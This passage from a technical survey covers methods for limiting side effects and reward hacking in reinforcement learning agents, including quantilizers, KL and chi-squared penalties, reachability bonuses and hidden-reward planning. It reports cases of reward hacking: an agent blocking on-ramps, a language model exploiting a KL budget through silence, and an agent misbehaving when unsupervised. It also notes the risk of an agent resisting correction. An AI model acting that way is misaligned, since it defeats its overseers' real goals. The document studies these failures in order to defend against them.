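| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

The games have no "do nothing" action, so in each situation the safe action was the one with the fewest violations. Each of the five overseers looked for one kind of wrong: harm, dishonesty, unfairness, a breach of autonomy or a breach of trust. This method solves much of the problem of choosing a weight, but the safe action, the overseers' instructions and the loss all rely on a list of harms. Damage that none of the three covers would not raise the weight.

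The method also learns from its violations, raising the weight only after they occur. A few lies in a game may be tolerable, but if a violation is irreversible, the increase comes too late to prevent the damage. Overman and Bayati themselves say that a limit on the long-run rate is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and recommend separate checks on individual actions for those.

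## Does improving a low-impact policy keep its impact low?

To use an impact penalty, designers have to choose a comparison state, a deviation measure and a weight. The 2016 suggestion seems to spare them this work, because they could start from a policy that already does little damage and improve it. Amodei and colleagues did not spell out why the improved policy would also do little damage, but if robust policy improvement is to help, the argument has to be something like this:

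1. The trusted policy has few side effects.
2. The new policy's return is at least as high as the trusted policy's under every plausible model of the world.
3. Therefore the new policy has few side effects.

The conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise, that a policy with a higher return never does more damage. Where side effects are a problem, this premise is false, because the reward doesn't account for the vase. The theory of robust improvement doesn't establish the premise either. Petrik and colleagues assume that the planner knows the true reward and is uncertain only about the transition probabilities. They say that estimating the reward from data is also straightforward, but data on the robot's rewards would only confirm that breaking a vase doesn't lower them.

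Adding the vase to the reward does not ensure that an improved policy will leave it intact. With the 3-point penalty considered earlier, a planner that knows about the long route will prefer it. But the guarantee still permits the short route, which earns more than the cautious program because the four steps it saves outweigh the penalty. The guarantee would limit damage only if damage were the whole reward, and the designers lack the measure of damage this would require.

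### Caution about the model

Robust improvement can still protect the vase by accident, as in the earlier example of the jammed wheels. Suppose the owners know that the long route earns 6, but know only that the short route earns between 5 and 8. The planner compares each route with the cautious program's 4 and picks the one with the larger guaranteed gain, which is the long route.

| Known range for the short route | Smallest gain, short route | Smallest gain, long route | Choice |
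|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 8 | 1 | 2 | long |
| 7 to 8 | 3 | 2 | short |

With the wider range, the robot does not break the vase. Once more data narrow the range to between 7 and 8, the robot takes the short route and breaks it. Breaking the vase is as harmful as before, and only the uncertainty about the robot's travel time has changed. If the data came from real trips, each trip along the short route also broke a vase.

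The same rule can reject harmless improvements. The planner would choose a route that breaks a vase and earns between 7 and 8 over a harmless detour through the next room that earns between 5 and 9.

In practice, unfamiliar actions and harmful ones overlap to some extent. A policy that avoids damage produces little data on damaging actions, so a planner that avoids actions with little data will avoid those too, at least for a while. Some researchers have therefore tried to directly limit how far a new policy can depart from the trusted one, however much data there is.

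### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed one such limit in 2015. A *quantilizer* ranks a trusted policy's possible actions by expected return, keeps the top-ranked actions that make up a fraction $q$ of the policy's probability, and picks at random from those. If the trusted policy reflects what people are likely to do, the result is a compromise between a human and an expected-reward maximiser, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015).

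Let $\pi_B(a)$ be the probability that the trusted policy takes action $a$, and $Q_q(a)$ the probability that the quantilizer does. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction and scales up what is left by $1/q$, so that the probabilities again add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than $1/q$ times as likely:

$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{\pi_B(a)}{q}$$

Now let $C(a) \ge 0$ be the damage that action $a$ does. Multiplying both sides by $C(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

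$$\sum_a Q_q(a)\,C(a) \ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_B(a)\,C(a)$$

The proof assumes only that $C$ is never negative, so the bound covers vases, wall sockets and kinds of damage nobody has thought of. Neither a safe set nor a guarantee about return can do this.

The trusted policy from the earlier example uses the short route on 5% of trips and the cautious program on the rest. We treat each route as a single action.

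| $q$ | Trips that break the vase | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying the trusted policy) | 5% | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 6 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 8 |

With $q = 0.1$, the top tenth consists of the 5% of trips that take the short route and another 5% that are cautious. The robot therefore breaks the vase on half of its trips, which is ten times as often as the trusted policy and equal to the limit, and earns 6 on average. The long route earns the same and breaks nothing, but the quantilizer can't choose it because the trusted policy never takes it.

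If the trusted policy never took the short route, the quantilizer wouldn't either, at any $q$. The quantilizer therefore does no damage if the trusted policy does none. But if the trusted policy causes a disaster once in ten thousand trips, the quantilizer can raise that rate to once in a thousand.

Taylor also proved that no other method earns more under the same limit. If a method made some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under $\pi_B$, it would break the limit in a world where that action did all the damage. So every action's probability is capped at $\pi_B(a)/q$, and the best method raises the highest-ranked actions to their caps first, as a quantilizer does.

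The bound weakens quickly when an agent makes many decisions. Suppose a shelf collapses only if the robot leans a box against it ten days in a row, and the trusted policy leans one there on a random 10% of days, so the chance of a collapse over ten days is one in ten billion. If leaning the box there saves time, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ that decides afresh each morning will do it every day, and the shelf will collapse. Quantilizing whole ten-day plans would keep the chance to at most one in a billion, but the agent would have to rank far more options. MIRI lists repeated games among the method's known weaknesses.

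In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) asks when quantilizing is better than copying the trusted behaviour. He splits true performance into the reward the agent sees and a hidden part, and assumes the trusted behaviour loses at most $k$ points on average through the hidden part. If the hidden part can only subtract, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its visible return minus $k/q$. Suppose the vase is worth 10 points, so $k = 0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$. Quantilizing with $q = 0.1$ then guarantees $6 - 5 = 1$, while copying guarantees $4.2 - 0.5 = 3.7$. In this example quantilizing is better only if the vase is worth less than 4 points, because all the extra return comes from breaking it.

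The guarantee disappears if the hidden part can also add value without limit. A cleaner might do some unrewarded harm and an equal amount of unrewarded good, such as watering the plants. An agent that picks the cleaner's fastest days could keep the harm and lose the watering. Carey proves that only exact copying has a guarantee in that case. *when to use quantilization*, a more informal discussion, describes the approach as suitable for tasks where a modest improvement on a human is enough and where people have conveyed everything important through either the reward or their own example.

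Carey tested quantilizers in three games, with mixed results. In each game, an agent that maximised a flawed reward scored well on it but badly on the real aim. For instance, a simulated hopper rewarded for leaning forward fell over. Quantilizers did better than these agents in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did much better in the hopper game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only game of the three where the theory gave a guarantee.

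### Penalties for departing from the trusted policy

A more common approach subtracts a penalty that grows with the difference between the new policy's probabilities and the trusted policy's. Two standard measures of that difference are the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in units called nats, and the chi-squared divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_B) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_B(a)}, \qquad \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_B) = \sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2}{\pi_B(a)} - 1$$

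They treat rare actions very differently. The table gives the divergence of a policy that always takes the short route.

| How often the trusted policy takes it | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0 | 19 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 999 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 999,999 |
| Never | infinite | infinite |

KL penalties are standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on a reward learned from people's judgements. There the trusted policy is usually the model as it was before this training. If $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, the best policy is

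$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_B(a)\, e^{R(a)/\beta}$$

where $R(a)$ is the return from action $a$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this by setting the derivative of the penalised objective to zero, and describes it as tilting the original policy exponentially towards the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the same formula as a belief update, with the original policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

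The robot's original odds of taking the short route are 1 to 19, and the formula multiplies them by $e^{4/\beta}$, since the short route earns 4 points more than the cautious program. With $\beta = 4$ the robot breaks the vase on 13% of trips, with $\beta = 1$ on 74%, and with $\beta = 0.5$ on more than 99%. If the short route earned 8 points more, the figure for $\beta = 4$ would rise to 28%. Unlike a quantilizer, a KL penalty with a fixed weight sets no fixed limit on how much more often the agent may do harm, because the increase depends on how much reward the harm brings.

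A language model can also depart from its original behaviour without further training, by writing $n$ answers and submitting the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a formula for the resulting probabilities, which implies that no answer becomes more than $n$ times as likely. Taylor's bound therefore applies with $n$ in place of $1/q$. If the robot drew ten trips from its trusted policy and chose the best, it would break the vase 40% of the time, within the bound of 50%. The paper also shows that for this family of methods, true reward changes direction at most once as the answers move away from the original distribution, so it may rise with a small departure and then fall with a larger one.

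### When the reward is only a proxy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace the missing premise with a weaker one. They assume only that the agent's reward is positively correlated with the true reward in the situations that the trusted policy encounters, not that it captures everything that matters. In traffic, for example, higher average speeds normally go with shorter journeys. An agent that maximised average speed in a simulator learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway fast and left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so nothing in their behaviour showed that the correlation would break down.

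The theorem uses a policy's occupancy measure, $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, which is the discounted share of time that the policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. Let $\tilde Z$ be the agent's reward and $Z$ the true reward, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the trusted policy, and let $c$ be the correlation between them. The proof looks at the part of the agent's reward that the true reward doesn't explain, $\tilde Z - cZ$. Its mean under the trusted policy is 0, so its mean under a new policy is

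$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde Z - cZ] = \sum_{s,a} (\mu_\pi - \mu_B)(\tilde Z - cZ)$$

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits this sum to the square root of a product. One factor is the variance of $\tilde Z - cZ$ under the trusted policy, which is $1 + c^2 - 2c^2 = 1 - c^2$. The other is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[Z] \ \ge\ \frac{1}{c}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde Z] - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_B)}\Big)$$

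The left side is the improvement in true reward over the trusted policy. If designers can make the right side positive, the true reward must have increased, even though they never observe it.

Suppose the trusted policy takes the short route on 1% of trips, the long route on 49% and the cautious program's route, with its pauses, on 50%. The three routes earn 8, 6 and 4 points respectively. The short route breaks a vase worth 20 points to the owners, so the true values are −12, 6 and 4. Across the trusted policy's trips, the correlation between points earned and true value is about 0.24.

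| Policy | Average true value | Trips that break the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | 4.8 | 1% |
| Highest reward | −12 | 100% |
| Highest lower bound | 5.3 | 4% |

Maximising the bound avoids the disaster and leaves the owners better off, mostly because the robot stops pausing. However, the robot also breaks the vase four times as often. The theorem concerns the total true reward, so here too the time saved can offset the damage.

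The correlation depends on how much the vase is worth. If the vase is worth 30 points, the correlation falls to 0.06, and above about 36 points it becomes negative and the theorem no longer applies. Designers need the correlation to set the weight of the penalty, but if they have never thought about the vase, they will probably overestimate the correlation.

If the trusted policy never breaks the vase, the theorem covers only new policies that never break it either. But it also excludes policies that take any other action the trusted policy never takes, even a harmless one. The theorem may not guarantee any improvement even for policies limited to actions the trusted policy takes. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, there are worlds where some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero.

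They compared penalties on occupancy measures with the usual penalties on action probabilities. The difference matters when small changes add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time chose actions close to the trusted policy's, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. They also prove that no penalty in a very general class of penalties on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward. For a chatbot whose whole reply counts as one action, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

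The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
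| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every agent did much worse than the trusted policy without a penalty, and better than it with the chi-squared penalty. These are strong results, and the blocked on-ramps were a side effect that the reward didn't account for. But, as in the grid-world tests of impact penalties, the table shows each method at its best weight, chosen using a score that designers wouldn't have. The chi-squared penalty still worked over a wider range of weights than the usual penalty.

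Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on this by planning for the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the agent's. The worst case has an exact formula:

$$c\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde Z] - \sqrt{1-c^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_B) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde Z]^2}$$

One policy in the robot example breaks the vase on 4% of trips. The 2024 bound guarantees that this policy gains 0.24 points, while the new bound guarantees 0.46, the actual gain. The new objective still chooses a policy that breaks the vase on about 4% of trips. The worst possible reward has no lower limit in places the trusted policy never goes, so the agent has to avoid them. In five environments, Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case returns than those trained by the 2024 method, and their results varied less when the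 assumed correlation was wrong or uncertain.

### When the trusted policy is itself a prediction

All of these limits assume that designers have the trusted policy itself, but for a language model they have only a prediction of how people write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes KL limits unreliable for advanced agents.

A good imitator has to give some probability to things that people never do, because it hasn't seen enough to rule them out. Suppose people never take the short route, but an imitator that has watched a thousand of their trips still gives it a probability of one in a thousand. A robot that always takes the short route then has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitator and an infinite KL divergence from the people. A limit of 7 nats on the divergence from the imitator permits this, even though the imitator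 is very accurate.

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of people's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter programs. For any program that predicts people well, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on predicts whatever earns the most reward. Both programs fit the records equally well, so the imitator gives some weight to both. If the extra code is 20 bits long, the longer program gets about a millionth of the shorter one's weight, so an agent that waits for the event and then pursues reward without restraint uses up at most about 14 nats over its whole lifetime.

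More training data barely helps. It rules out events that have already happened, but simple new events keep occurring, as developers of self-driving cars have found. Total variation distance, another common measure, is worse. It would let the robot move 10% of its trips to the short route even if the designers had the real trusted policy and that policy never took the short route.

In an experiment, a language model played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral, an open model, played the student and also served as the trusted policy. The teacher had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation. It learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. An empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used most of the budget. After that, Mixtral itself predicted silence,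 so staying silent used almost none of it.

A conversation 10 nats away from the original policy can have a probability as high as one in 22,000 under that policy. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the human conversations behind the model included such a teacher. When another language model compared transcripts, it rated the original teacher above the 20-nat teacher in 89% of cases and above the 10-nat teacher in 85%. In longer conversations, the silent share stayed the same or grew while the average divergence per word fell, so developers who track only the average could miss the change.

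The experiment confirms the theory's claim that an agent can use a small budget to switch to a simple behaviour that people wouldn't show, but not its claim that the most rewarding behaviours are generally simple. Both models were far weaker than today's, but the theory suggests that better prediction won't remove the problem, since it arises even for an ideal predictor.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator instead. For each action, it uses the lowest probability given by any sufficiently plausible explanation of the people's behaviour. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the imitator never overestimates how likely people are to do something. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then also within that budget of the people themselves.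 If people never take the short route under one plausible explanation, the robot is not allowed to take it. The agent needs less help over time, but as of 2024 nobody knew how to compute such an imitator, even approximately, for a real language model.

### Improving without staying close

Any limit on how far a policy can move from the original also limits how much it can improve. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this objection to the KL penalty and instead steers training towards policies for which the learned reward is likely to be accurate. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a language model trained on a pessimistic reward did better without a KL penalty than with one, although it moved far from the original model. Both methods correct for a reward that misjudges answers, so they would help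 with a side effect only if the reward was meant to account for it.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) doesn't use a trusted policy. Its agent first learns from experience that contains no cheating. When a later experience brings an unexpected reward, the agent simulates its further training twice, once with that experience and once without. It scores both resulting policies by its current estimate of what is valuable, and keeps the experience only if including it doesn't lower the score.

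One of their tests resembles the delivery robot's problem. The shortest path to a goal crosses a forbidden square, and the agent loses points for crossing it only when a supervisor is present. The supervisor was always present during the agent's early training but was later absent half the time, and an ordinary agent learned to cross the square when the supervisor was absent. The new agent avoided the square because a policy that crossed it more often was worse according to its existing estimate. Across four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, the method did about as well as training on the true reward.

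The agent avoided the square because it had learned that crossing it was bad. If early training had never penalised a broken vase, the agent would give the short route a higher estimated value than the long one. Opryshko and colleagues designed the method to accept shorter paths as ordinary gains in skill, so it would accept the short route.

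## Keeping options open when the true goal is unknown

An agent that has learned nothing about the value of a vase may still have a reason not to break it, because somebody might later give the agent a task that needs an intact vase. Several researchers have formalized this idea by assuming that people have a true reward, which covers everything they care about, and that the agent doesn't know this reward. Under this assumption, a side effect is harmful if it lowers the true reward that the agent could still achieve. The agent can keep this achievable reward high, without knowing which states matter, by keeping many states within reach.

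### What a way back to the start guarantees

The simplest result of this kind is the bound that limits the attainable utility penalty for reversible changes. Turner and colleagues prove it in an appendix to their SafeLife paper, and it applies to the true reward as well. Let $V^*_R(s)$ be the highest discounted return that an agent starting in state $s$ can get from the reward function $R$. If the agent can certainly get from $s$ back to the starting state $s_0$ within $k$ steps, then for every $R$ with values between 0 and 1,

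$$V^*_R(s_0) - V^*_R(s) \ \le\ \frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}$$

To see why, suppose the agent goes back to the start and then acts optimally from there. At worst it earns nothing on the way, so $V^*_R(s) \ge \gamma^k V^*_R(s_0)$. The loss is therefore at most $(1-\gamma^k)\,V^*_R(s_0)$, and no return can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$.

At the end of the long route, the delivery robot is 4 steps from home. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its best achievable return under any such reward has fallen by at most 3.9, on a scale that goes up to 100. The short route breaks the vase, which the robot can't undo, so the bound doesn't apply. If the true reward is 1 per step while the vase is whole, the best achievable return falls from 100 to 0.

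The bound holds for all these rewards at once, so designers don't have to specify that the vase matters. The state description still has to record the vase, as it does for the rule about going back. The bound also assumes that the agent can always get back. If the return succeeds only with probability $p$, the same argument gives $V^*_R(s) \ge p\,\gamma^k V^*_R(s_0)$, so a 10% risk of getting stuck can lose a tenth of the value. The range of the reward limits how much harm the trip back can do. If the true reward varies over a range ten times as wide, the possible loss is ten times as large.

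The bound also covers only what the agent *could* achieve from now on. It leaves out harm that people suffer before anybody corrects the agent, for instance while a chair blocks a fire exit. And the agent can't act on the true reward until somebody tells it what that reward is.

Turner acknowledges in the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that in many environments no agent can keep the starting state reachable. The flowers in the vase wilt even if the robot stands still. A task may use something up, as with the omelette, or another person may, as with the sushi. In these cases the bound gives no information, whether the agent is careful or reckless.

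The proof works for any two states, so designers could replace the starting state with the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. This solves the sushi example but not the egg example. It only partly helps in the flower example, because the flowers wilt further while the agent travels to the comparison state.

### Rewarding the agent for what it could do next

Instead of protecting one state, designers can protect the ability to reach many. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues treat the current task as the first of two. The second is unknown, and it begins in whatever state the first one leaves behind. The agent earns a bonus for being able to do it:

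$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\ \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

Future task $i$ is to reach a particular goal state, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps this takes from $s$ under the best policy. $F(i)$ is the probability of that task, which they set equal for all goal states. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before then, as if the task had that chance of ending at each step. They expect these simple tasks to stand in for more complicated ones. For example, if the agent leaves each of two vases intact, it can also do a task that needs both.

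With $\gamma$ close to 1, the delivery robot gets almost all of its bonus at the end. The long route leaves all 11 states reachable and earns $6 + \beta$, while the short route leaves 6 states reachable and earns $8 + 6\beta/11$. The robot therefore takes the long route and spares the vase if $\beta$ is above 4.4.

A bonus for being able to return to the start is the special case with only one future task. Like the unreachability penalty, it ignores any further damage once the agent can no longer return. With many future tasks, a cook who has to break eggs still loses much more of the bonus by also setting fire to the kitchen.

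The basic bonus has a serious flaw, however. Suppose a carton of milk will go sour unless the robot freezes it, and nobody has asked the robot to do so. A robot that keeps the milk fresh can still do tasks that need fresh milk, and it can let the milk go sour later if a task calls for that. In a two-state model of this kind, the robot gains by intervening whenever

$$F(\text{fresh}) > (1-\gamma)\,F(\text{sour})$$

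With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent leaves the milk alone only if tasks that need sour milk are at least a hundred times as likely as tasks that need fresh milk. For the same reason, the agent would take food away from a person about to eat it. Krakovna and colleagues give the first formal definition of this interference. The bonus gives the agent an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed, some policy earns a larger bonus than the comparison policy, which represents what happens by default.

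Their remedy is to filter the future tasks. They run the comparison policy from the start for as long as the agent has been working, and imagine a second agent that begins the future task from the resulting state. The real agent earns the bonus for a task only once both agents have reached its goal. If the real agent needs $n$ steps and the imagined one needs $n'$, and nothing is left to chance, the value of the task is

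$$\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')} = \gamma^{n'} - \max\big\{0,\ \gamma^{n'} - \gamma^{n}\big\}$$

The last term equals one state's contribution to the relative reachability penalty of Krakovna and colleagues. The agent cannot change $n'$, so maximising the bonus amounts to minimising that penalty. Krakovna and colleagues had justified their formula mainly by intuition, but here it follows from an assumption about future tasks.

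The filter also removes the incentive to interfere. A task's value never exceeds $\gamma^{n'}$, and an agent that follows the comparison policy gets exactly $\gamma^{n'}$ for every task, so no other policy earns a larger bonus. For example, once the customer has eaten the sushi in the imagined world, tasks that need the sushi are worth nothing, whatever the agent does.

This proof fails when the environment is random. Suppose a person walks into the room 10% of the time and knocks over a vase. The agent should let the vase break when, and only when, it would have broken anyway. To do this, it would have to compare the outcome of its actions with what would have happened on that particular day, which can't be replayed outside a simulator.

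Krakovna and colleagues want the comparison policy to represent the default, even a bad one, because the agent doesn't cause the default's bad outcomes. Its purpose therefore differs from that of the "known safe" policy that Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016. If the comparison were a trusted program that waters the plants, dry plants would count as the agent's side effect.

They also apply the comparison policy from the beginning of the episode, so an agent rewarded once for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may put it back. To prevent this, they propose rewarding the agent for every step in which the vase is safe, so that putting it back would lose reward. They argue that designers should be able to do this because it only requires them to specify the task.

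The experiments used small grid worlds, including two new puzzles in which the agent has to collect coins without pushing boxes into places where they get stuck. The coins vanish when the agent takes them, so the task itself is irreversible. The table gives the average number of undesirable acts per episode. These acts are interference in the sushi world and side effects in the others.

| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box | 2 boxes, 2 coins | 3 boxes, 3 coins |
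|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no filter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Filter, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory on the largest puzzle. A neural network that estimates the distance to any goal could handle that puzzle, but it left about a third of the side effects. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of $\beta$ and chose the highest at which the agent still did its task. A designer could choose $\beta$ the same way in practice, because this method doesn't depend on a hidden safety score, as the choice of weights did in the earlier tests of impact penalties.

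Counting how many states the agent can reach is not enough. If the agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, it might lose some options and gain as many others, so a measure of its total control would stay the same even though the vase broke. The bonus avoids this by checking each task separately. But it checks only what the agent can do, a limit that *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also points out in attainable utility. For example, a robot could take away its owners' options without losing its own by moving the vase to a shelf only it can reach.

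### When people state the goal later

The future-task bonus assumes that a second task will come along. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, assume instead that there is one true reward and that the agent finds out about it late. A person knows the true reward $R$, while the agent knows only a probability distribution over possible rewards. At a random time $t$ the person reveals $R$, and from then on the agent follows the best policy for it. Until then it learns nothing about $R$. Its expected return is

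$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i\,\bar R(s_i) \;+\; \gamma^t\,\bar V(s_t)\Big]$$

where $\bar R(s)$ is the average of the possible rewards in state $s$, and $\bar V(s)$ is the average of the best returns that the agent could get from $s$ under each of them. The agent therefore has to balance doing well on its best guess now against being in a good position when the news arrives.

Suppose the delivery robot's owners will say after one step whether they mind the vase being broken. If they do, the robot loses 10 points for breaking it. Let $q$ be the probability that they mind.

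| Choice | Expected return | With $q = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Short route at once | $8 - 10q$ | 5 |
| Long route at once | 6 | 6 |
| Pause, then choose | $7(1-q) + 5q$ | 6.4 |

Pausing is best if $q$ is between 12.5% and 50%. The robot gives up a point to keep both routes open until it knows more. If $q$ is below 12.5%, the robot breaks the vase at once, so keeping options open is not always best. Economists also study the value of this flexibility, and *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) traces the idea to work by Arrow and Fisher in 1974.

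An intact vase is worth keeping even if the owners are as likely to want it broken as whole, because the robot can break it later but cannot mend it. Turner and colleagues show that if the average reward is the same in every state, the agent should consider only $\bar V$.

In general, planning with a hidden reward is PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and any amount of time. It becomes much easier if the person has the same probability $p$ of speaking up at each step. The agent's prospects then don't depend on how long it has already waited, and it can plan as in an ordinary decision process with the reward

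$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar R(s) + p\,\bar V(s)$$

and the discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$. Turner and colleagues also rewrite this reward in a form that resembles an impact penalty:

$$\bar R(s_i) \;-\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s_i^{\varnothing}) - V^*_R(s_i)\big]$$

Here $s_i^{\varnothing}$ is the state after $i$ steps of doing nothing. The penalty's weight, which designers otherwise find by trial and error, now depends on the chance of a correction at each step. It is about 0.01 if that chance is 1% and 0.11 if it is 10%. However, Turner and colleagues did not derive any existing penalty as an exact solution, and they say that the choice of comparison state and deviation measure "remains more of an art than a science".

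The attainable utility method penalises gains in ability, but here the agent earns a bonus for them. Turner and colleagues warn that in a shared world, such an agent might prevent people from correcting it, or go so far away that they can no longer reach it. The theorem excludes this danger by assuming that the agent's actions don't affect when the person speaks.

They used this new standard to test attainable utility in the earlier grid worlds with the crate and the pacing person. The score was the true reward over the first 10 steps plus the best return achievable afterwards. With 1,000 random true rewards, the agent with the penalty scored higher than an ordinary agent in 78% of cases in the crate world. In the world with the pacing person, it did so in only 49% of cases, though its average score was slightly higher. They could not explain the difference.

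Another test used a true reward that gives 1 point per step at the goal and subtracts 2 for the side effect. The penalised agent scored 472 points higher than the ordinary one in the crate world and 495 higher in the other world. With the opposite reward, which favoured the side effect, it scored only 2 and 20 points lower. Avoiding the side effect therefore helped much more if people disliked it than it hurt if they wanted it, because the agent could still cause it after step 10.

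### Robust improvement with an uncertain reward

An agent may have to act without ever learning the true reward. Robust policy improvement can handle this if the uncertainty set contains reward functions instead of transition models. As before, the planner looks for the policy with the largest worst-case gain over the trusted policy, but it now compares the two policies under each possible reward function.

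Suppose the delivery robot's true reward is either the delivery reward alone or the delivery reward minus 10 if a vase breaks. The trusted policy is the cautious program, which earns 4 under either reward.

| Policy | Delivery alone | Delivery minus 10 for a broken vase | Smallest gain over the cautious program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 8 | −2 | −6 |
| Long route | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Cautious program | 4 | 4 | 0 |

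The planner still chooses the long route, but now because of the vase. When only travel times were uncertain, more data about them could lead the robot to break the vase. Here such data make no difference. The owners need only suspect that the vase might matter, but someone still has to include that possibility in the uncertainty set.

A broader set of possible reward functions can work without mentioning the vase. Suppose the owners are sure about the delivery reward but attach an unknown value, between $-c$ and $c$, to each state in which the robot might leave the room. The long route and the cautious program end in the same state, so the long route gains 2 over the cautious program whatever the values are. The short route ends in a different state, which could be worse by up to $2c$, so its guaranteed gain is $4 - 2c$. When $c$ is above 1, this is less than 2, so the planner takes the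 long route.

This is close to the apparent aim of the 2016 suggestion. The trusted program also delivers the box, so the robot incurs no penalty for completing its task, whereas it might if the comparison were with doing nothing. However, every departure from the program's final state counts as a possible loss, even if the difference is that the plants have been watered. And if the program broke the vase, the planner would have to allow that an intact vase might be worse than a broken one.

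The guarantee depends on the part of the reward that the owners are sure about. Suppose they are sure of nothing, so the set contains the negative of every reward in it. A policy that gains 2 over the trusted policy under $R$ then loses 2 under $-R$. Every policy's worst-case gain is therefore at most zero, and the planner can do no better than copy the trusted policy. An agent can still be useful in this situation, but only if it learns more about the goal later, because it can keep its options open until then and choose once it knows.

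The set of possible rewards therefore has to be wide enough to include one that penalises the harm, and narrow enough to permit some improvement. One reason Turner and colleagues give for not using robust optimisation in SafeLife is that they did not assume they could specify this set. Liu and colleagues narrow theirs by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Designers can then use the weights of the worst-case reward to see which features their policy is most exposed to. If a vase is not among the features, the weights cannot show whether the policy puts it at risk.

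Another possibility is to infer the set of possible rewards. Inverse reward design considers every reward that would have made sense in the training environment and avoids risk under all of them. As Krakovna and colleagues note, this keeps the agent away from beneficial new states as well as harmful ones. Shah and others (2019) use the state of the room as evidence. If a vase is still whole in a busy room, people have probably been taking care not to break it.

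### Regret instead of gain

The planner could also compare its policy with the best one for each possible reward. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, define a policy's regret under a reward as the best achievable return minus the policy's return. They look for the policy whose largest regret across the possible rewards is smallest, and prefer this to maximising the worst-case return, which they consider too conservative.

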